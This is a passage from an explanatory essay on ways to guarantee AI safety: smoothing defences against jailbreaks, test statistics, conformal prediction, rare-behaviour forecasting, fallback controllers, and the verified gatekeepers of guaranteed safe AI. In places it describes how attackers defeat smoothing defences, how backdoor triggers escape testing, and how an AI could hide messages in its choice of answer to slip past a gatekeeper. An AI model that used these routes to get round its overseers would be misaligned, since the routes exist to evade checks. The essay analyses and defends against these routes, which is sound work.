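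So k is an assumed bound that describes the attack rather than the model. It is also the reverse of a smoothness assumption, because the defence works only if the model responds sharply to small changes in the attack string. That is plausible for strings that an optimizer has tuned character by character, but much less so for a jailbreak in ordinary language, such as a persuasive story, which remains readable despite the typos. An attacker can also test candidate strings against random changes in advance and keep those that still work. If k is larger than the defender believes, the system can be unsafe even when the defence's calculated success rate is close to 100%.

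A follow-up paper, *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025), weakens the assumption by allowing an attack to keep some probability ε of succeeding after k characters have changed. It estimates ε from experiments with known attacks. The weaker assumption is more realistic, but the estimate may not hold for new attacks.

### Two meanings of semantic smoothing

Jiabao Ji and colleagues proposed a related defence called semantic smoothing in 2024. It replaces random typos with changes that should preserve meaning, such as paraphrases and summaries, and then combines the model's responses. This is better suited to jailbreaks written in ordinary language. But another language model writes the paraphrases, and the attacker's text can influence what it writes. The overlap between the paraphrases of two prompts therefore has no simple formula like the one for Gaussian noise or random deletion.

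*Semantic Smoothing for Language Models via Distribution Estimation and Embeddings* (Balasundaram, Narashiman and colleagues, 2026) uses the same name for a different method, one for predicting the next word after a context that is rare in the training data. The method borrows statistics from similar contexts, for example by using what follows "big" to help predict what follows "enormous". It does not add noise to prompts or defend against attackers.

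It does rest on a Lipschitz assumption. Each possible next word has a score, and the assumption is that this score changes by at most L times the distance between the vectors of two contexts, apart from an error of at most ε. Balasundaram and colleagues prove that the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of next-word probabilities, a standard measure of how much they differ, is then at most

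2L · (distance between the context vectors) + 4ε.

With L = 1, a distance of 0.05 and no error, the divergence is at most 0.1, so no word's probability differs by more than about 0.22. They correctly point out that text generated by a transformer satisfies the assumption, with L equal to the length of the longest word vector, but this concerns only the model's last step, from the context vector to the scores. A one-word edit can still move the context vector a long way, so the result doesn't limit how sharply a model responds to its prompt.

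In their experiments, borrowing from similar words consistently improved the predictions of simple models that use only the previous word. The method doesn't use the value of L, and if the assumption fails, the predictions merely get worse.

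## Guarantees that do not need smoothness

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee by making a model smooth. Other methods, such as exact verification of small networks, work however erratically the model's output changes with its input. Each relies on another assumption instead of smoothness, for example that future users will resemble the test users, or that engineers have modeled a machine correctly.

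### What a clean test record allows

Suppose a model fails on a share p of its inputs. If testers draw n inputs independently at random, the chance that all of them pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. The largest failure rate that a clean record leaves open at 95% confidence is the p for which this chance is 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3.

For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. *Estimating the chances of something that hasn't happened yet* (Cook, 2010) explains this "rule of three" in the same way, and *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2022) describes 3/n as a good approximation. Even with ten tests, the rule gives a limit of 30%, compared with the exact 26%.

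Ten thousand tests without a failure therefore bound the failure rate at about 0.03%, which still allows 300,000 failures in a billion uses. Lowering that bound to one expected failure in a billion uses would take three billion tests without a failure.

The tests also have to be independent. If 10,000 prompts are 100 questions each worded 100 ways, they may provide little more evidence than 100 tests, which would only bound the failure rate at 3%.

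Redundancy can reduce the number of tests needed, as Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. Suppose two filters have each passed 10,000 tests, and harm occurs only if both fail. If the resulting limit of 0.0003 on each filter's failure rate holds and the filters fail independently, the combined failure rate is at most 0.0003², or about 90 failures in a billion uses. But independence is a strong assumption for AI systems. Different language models often failed the same question in *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly and colleagues, 2026), a test whose questions are easy for people.

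The bound also applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs. Suppose one prompt in a million makes a model fail. A random test of 10,000 prompts has a 99% chance of missing every such prompt, but an attacker who finds one can send it every time. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

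A guarantee based on past performance can fail even without an attacker. For example, a self-driving car might complete a million safe miles, and other drivers might then get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. The safe miles would then no longer give a bound on the accident rate.

Mangal, Sarangmath and colleagues apply the same statistical idea to smoothness in *Probabilistic Lipschitz Analysis of Neural Networks*. They try to prove that a Lipschitz bound holds for most random pairs of nearby inputs, rather than for every pair. This weaker condition is easier to satisfy, but it requires a statistical model of the inputs, and an attacker can look for pairs that violate the bound.

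### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. In place of smoothness it assumes exchangeability, meaning that the calibration cases and the new case could be shuffled together without changing their joint probability. *Differentiable Conformal Training for LLM Reasoning Factuality* (2026) sets out the standard algorithm. For 90% coverage with 99 calibration cases, it works as follows:

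1. Take 99 labelled pictures that played no part in training. Give each a score that is high when the classifier did badly, such as 1 minus the probability it gave to the correct label.
2. Sort the scores and take the one in position 0.9 · (99 + 1) = 90. Suppose it is 0.85.
3. For a new picture, return every label whose score is at most 0.85, which means every label with a probability of at least 15%. If the classifier gives "cat" 60%, "fox" 25% and "dog" 10%, the set contains "cat" and "fox".

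By exchangeability, the score of the new picture's correct label is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 100 scores. The set contains the correct label if that score is among the first 90, which has a probability of 90%. This argument does not depend on how the classifier works. A bad classifier produces large, unhelpful sets, but they still contain the correct label 90% of the time.

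That 90% is an average over cases. If 80% of prompts are easy and the sets cover 98% of those, coverage on the hard prompts could be as low as 58%. Ye, Pan and Li (2026) address this in *Conditional Factuality Controlled LLMs with Generalization Certificates via Conformal Sampling* by using a threshold that depends on features of the prompt. In their experiments, coverage was close to the target in every difficulty group.

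The 90% is also an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 cases, the threshold's true coverage has a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so an unlucky developer could end up with 85%. With 9,999 cases, the standard deviation falls to 0.3 points.

### Filtering false claims and following changing data

Christopher Mohri and Tatsunori Hashimoto adapted the method to language models in 2024. Their program splits an answer into separate claims and gives each one a risk score for being false. It then deletes every claim whose score reaches a threshold, which can be set using, for example, 99 past answers. Each past answer is ranked by the lowest risk score among its false claims, and answers without false claims rank highest. If the threshold is the tenth-lowest of these 99 values, the chance that any false claim survives in a new answer is at most 10%.

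A filter can meet this target by deleting nearly everything, so its usefulness still depends on the quality of the risk scores. *Inference-Time Conformal Reasoning with Valid Factuality Control for Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar method while the model is still reasoning. Coverage met the target at every level tested, whichever type of function estimated the uncertainty, as the theory predicts.

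The guarantee also depends on how false claims are identified. In *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Improving Factuality of Generations by Large Language Models* (2026), another model can do this by comparing each claim with a reference text. Any error this model misses doesn't count towards the 10%.

Exchangeability fails when the data change, and there are two well-known ways to respond. In 2019, Ryan Tibshirani and colleagues gave more weight to the kinds of calibration cases that have become more common. If hard prompts rise from 20% to 40% of the total, each hard calibration case counts double and each easy one counts three quarters. This works if the developer knows how the mix of inputs has changed and if the right answer to each input has stayed the same.

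Isaac Gibbs and Emmanuel Candès proposed a method in 2021 that needs neither condition. After each case, it updates the error rate α that it uses to choose the next threshold:

new α = old α + γ · (target error rate − error),

where the error is 1 if the set missed the right answer and 0 otherwise. With a target of 10% and γ = 0.01, one miss lowers α by 0.009, which makes later sets larger, and each success raises it by 0.001. The two balance when there are nine successes for every miss. Starting from α = 0.1, the share of misses over 10,000 cases is guaranteed to be within about 0.9 percentage points of the target, even if an adversary chooses the data.

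However, someone has to supply the right answer after every case, and the guarantee limits only the long-run average miss rate. All the misses could come in one week. That may be tolerable for sales forecasts, but not when a single miss could be catastrophic.

### Forecasting rare behaviour

A developer with 1,000 test prompts may want to know what will happen in 100,000 uses. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) gets more information from each prompt by measuring its elicitation probability, the chance that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. Even if no test response showed that behaviour, one prompt might have a one-in-a-million chance of producing it and another a one-in-ten-thousand chance.

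The method then estimates how the highest of these probabilities grows with the number of prompts. It converts each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), and fits a straight line between the ten highest scores and the logarithm of how rare they are. Extending the line gives the forecast. In the illustration below, each tenfold increase in prompts reduces −ln p for the highest probability by a third.

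| Number of prompts | Typical highest probability | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.0001% | measured |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | measured |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1.7% | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 6.5% | forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested this with prompts that asked Claude models about 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They used 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when forecasting from 900 prompts to 90,000. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were very far off. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model.

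In these tests, the behaviour was usually one specific harmful sentence, whose probability is easy to calculate. A smaller experiment sampled whole responses and looked for a key ingredient or technique. When no test prompt had more than a 50% chance of producing the behaviour but a later prompt did, the forecast predicted this 75% of the time.

Many small probabilities can also add up to a large risk. If each of 100,000 prompts has a one in 100,000 chance of producing a harmful response, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

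The forecast goes beyond the rule of three only because it assumes that the distribution has a regular tail. The straight line is justified if the highest scores behave like those of a Gumbel distribution, one of three standard types in extreme value theory. This is a smoothness assumption about how risk is spread across prompts, not about how the model responds to a change in one prompt. As with a Lipschitz bound, test data can contradict the assumption but cannot confirm it beyond the tested range.

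The forecast would fail if the model had a hidden trigger, such as a deliberately planted backdoor. If one prompt in 100,000 contains a phrase that always causes harm, a test of 1,000 prompts has a 99% chance of missing the phrase, and the model's responses to the other prompts would not reveal it. Jones and colleagues also assume that prompts in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test, which adaptive attackers would violate. Their largest forecasts covered 1,000 times as many prompts as the test, whereas popular models receive billions.

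Another way to study rare events is to make them more common and then correct for the change. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) alters a model's internal states to create an unsafe version. If that version is 2,000 times as likely as the original to write a certain harmful response, each such response counts as 1/2,000 of a failure. The method can estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have only a 5% chance of including a failure. The method could still underestimate the risk if the unsafe version seldom produces a kind of harm that the original can produce.

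Ordinary sampling measures rare behaviours poorly, even with realistic prompts. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) reports that OpenAI simulates deployment to measure how common certain behaviours are, but that the simulation becomes imprecise when the behaviours are rare enough.

### A fallback controller

Engineers can also let an untrusted controller run a machine, with a safe controller ready to take over before an accident. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes the usual design, which combines a high-performance controller with no guarantee, a simple safe controller, and a monitor that switches between them.

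The car from the earlier example is closing on the car ahead at 10 metres per second and can brake at 5 metres per second squared. A neural network drives it, making a decision every half second. The network's worst possible action is to accelerate at 3 metres per second squared.

1. Half a second of full acceleration uses up 5.4 metres of the gap and raises the closing speed to 11.5 metres per second.
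2. Braking from that speed takes another 11.5²/(2 · 5) = 13.2 metres.
3. The monitor can therefore accept any command while the gap is above 18.6 metres. Below that, it brakes.

The guarantee holds however erratic the network is, because the calculation covers every command it could give. The safe controller only has to stop the car, not drive it well.

If engineers can prove only that the brakes deliver 4 metres per second squared, the monitor has to take over at 21.9 metres, which restricts the network more. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes a system meant to reduce this restriction for mobile robots. The system has several safe controllers and calculates the region from which each one can recover under current conditions. It stayed safe when the researchers deliberately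 introduced faults.

Worn brakes would undermine this guarantee as they did the earlier proof, because the monitor would still accept full acceleration at a gap of 19 metres. The monitor also needs accurate measurements of the gap and the speed. In *Towards Safe World Models*, a survey of AI systems that learn to predict the effects of actions, Yu (2026) warns that accurate predictions don't establish safety, because errors in observation, memory or execution can still lead to unsafe decisions.

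The proof that the safe controller works can also depend on smoothness. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (2025) notes that some methods for checking such proofs rely on a neural network's Lipschitz constant, as the grid checks described earlier do.

Some systems have no safe state to return to, unlike a car, which can stop. A language-model agent, for example, cannot recall a sent email or restore a deleted database that has no backup. The monitor would have to block irreversible actions in advance, which requires a way to recognize them.

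### Checking the answer instead of the model

A proof assistant such as Lean checks every step of a mathematical proof against fixed rules. If a language model writes 1,000 faulty proofs and one correct one, the checker accepts only the correct one. An erratic model wastes computing time, but it cannot get a false theorem accepted unless the checker has a flaw. The checker can be very small; *Provably Safe AI* (Tegmark, 2025) puts it at 300 lines of Python.

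The same approach works for programs. A person writes a specification of what the program must do, and a model writes the program along with a proof that it meets the specification for every possible input. Tegmark reported success rates of 82% in the programming language Dafny, 44% in Rust and 27% in Lean. The test contained about 12,500 tasks, according to the seminar notice *Benchmarks for AI-assisted Formal Verification*. A harder test uses a cryptography library that people rely on, where checking a single function can take an expert days. GPT-5-mini, a small model from 2025, reproduced 17 of 65 proofs. Newer models should do better, and a low success rate makes the method slower, but not unsafe.

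The weak point of such a proof is the specification, which can omit a requirement. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires the output to be in ascending order but doesn't require it to contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list can be proved to meet this specification. This omission is easy to spot, but one in the specification for an operating system would be much harder to spot, and nobody knows how to write a specification for "give good medical advice".

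### Guaranteed safe AI

A proof about a program covers its outputs, but harm usually depends on what happens afterwards. Dalrymple and colleagues, a group of 17 researchers that includes Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, propose extending output checking to the physical world. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three components:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain.
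- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or puts an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The AI system can remain a black box. In one version of the idea, a gatekeeper between the system and the world lets an action through only if it comes with a valid proof.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues calculate that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a plan that is provably safe in the model for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps but only 37% after 1,000. They therefore suggest approving an AI system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again.

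In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson objects that proofs apply to symbols, not to the world. Engineers formally checked the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but the proof did not cover the landing itself. He cites an estimate that software accounts for about 20% of the risk in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80% of the risk. He also asks how a buyer could know that a machine matches the one described in its proof.

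Dickson's best-known criticism is of the idea of a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make anything harmful. He argues that proving this would require simulating the 36 trillion cells of a human body for years, whereas a leading simulation in 2022 covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

Nora Ammann, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, replies that a world model has to be correct but not exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can still support a proof that something with a melting point of 60 degrees won't melt. For viruses, she suggests checking whether any of a virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell, and refusing to make the virus if one might. This would also block some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require simulating a body. Steve Omohundro, who also co-wrote the proposal, commented that the synthesizer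 could accept only sequences that a safety board had approved.

An approved list answers Dickson's objection about simulation, because the proof then only has to show that the machine obeys the list. Biologists decide what belongs on it. Ammann's more ambitious version still depends on biologists knowing every way a sequence could cause harm.

Zac Hatfield-Dodds makes a similar point about the whole proposal in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He argues that using a world model still leaves somebody to show that it matches reality, and he would rather analyse specific threats directly. He also considers even small language models far too large to verify, though this matters less for a gatekeeper, which checks a model's actions instead of its weights.

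Ammann accepts that the approach doesn't suit chatbots, because natural language is too open to specify what is safe. She expects it to work in areas that scientists understand well, such as electricity grids and supply chains. She suggests a version of the fallback design for controlling machines, in which the verifier proves only that the safe controller could still recover after the next two steps. In a comment on her reply, Hatfield-Dodds complained that advocates cite narrow, well-understood areas to argue that the method is feasible, but powerful general AI to argue that it is necessary. That is a fair criticism of the strongest claims, although a method that protected only power grids would still be valuable.

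She also discusses how a capable AI system might hide a message or a weakness in a correct answer. If there are many correct answers, its choice among them can carry information. She proposes requiring a proof that the answer is the only correct one. The system can then only give that answer or decline, which conveys at most one bit. Few practical problems have just one acceptable solution, so she also suggests a weaker rule that limits how much information the choice can carry.

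### From physical systems to software

The largest attempt to build this is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme run by the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple started the programme and Ammann now directs it. ARIA cancelled an £18 million plan to fund a team to develop specialized AI for the project, and moved the money to mathematical tools that could serve many kinds of system. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that general models were improving so quickly that he expected them to acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway.

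ARIA later dropped a second round of funding for physical applications and made cybersecurity the main focus, according to its programme page, *Safeguarded AI*. ARIA had originally assumed that high-risk AI might not become openly available, which it now considers false. In the updated programme thesis from May 2026, also titled *Safeguarded AI*, Ammann adds that timely international agreement to use gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

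Dickson's objection has the least force for software, because the proof describes something close to what runs. In an earlier American military research programme, formally verified components, including the core of an operating system, also withstood sustained attacks by expert testers, even on a crewed helicopter. The change of focus means that the original idea still has no large demonstration. It doesn't show that the physical version fails, since ARIA's stated reasons were the speed of AI progress and the political outlook.

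Ammann expects that as AI systems take over writing proofs, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and the assumptions behind them. The programme is therefore also developing tools that search for counterexamples and hidden assumptions, so that people can check whether a specification describes what they want.
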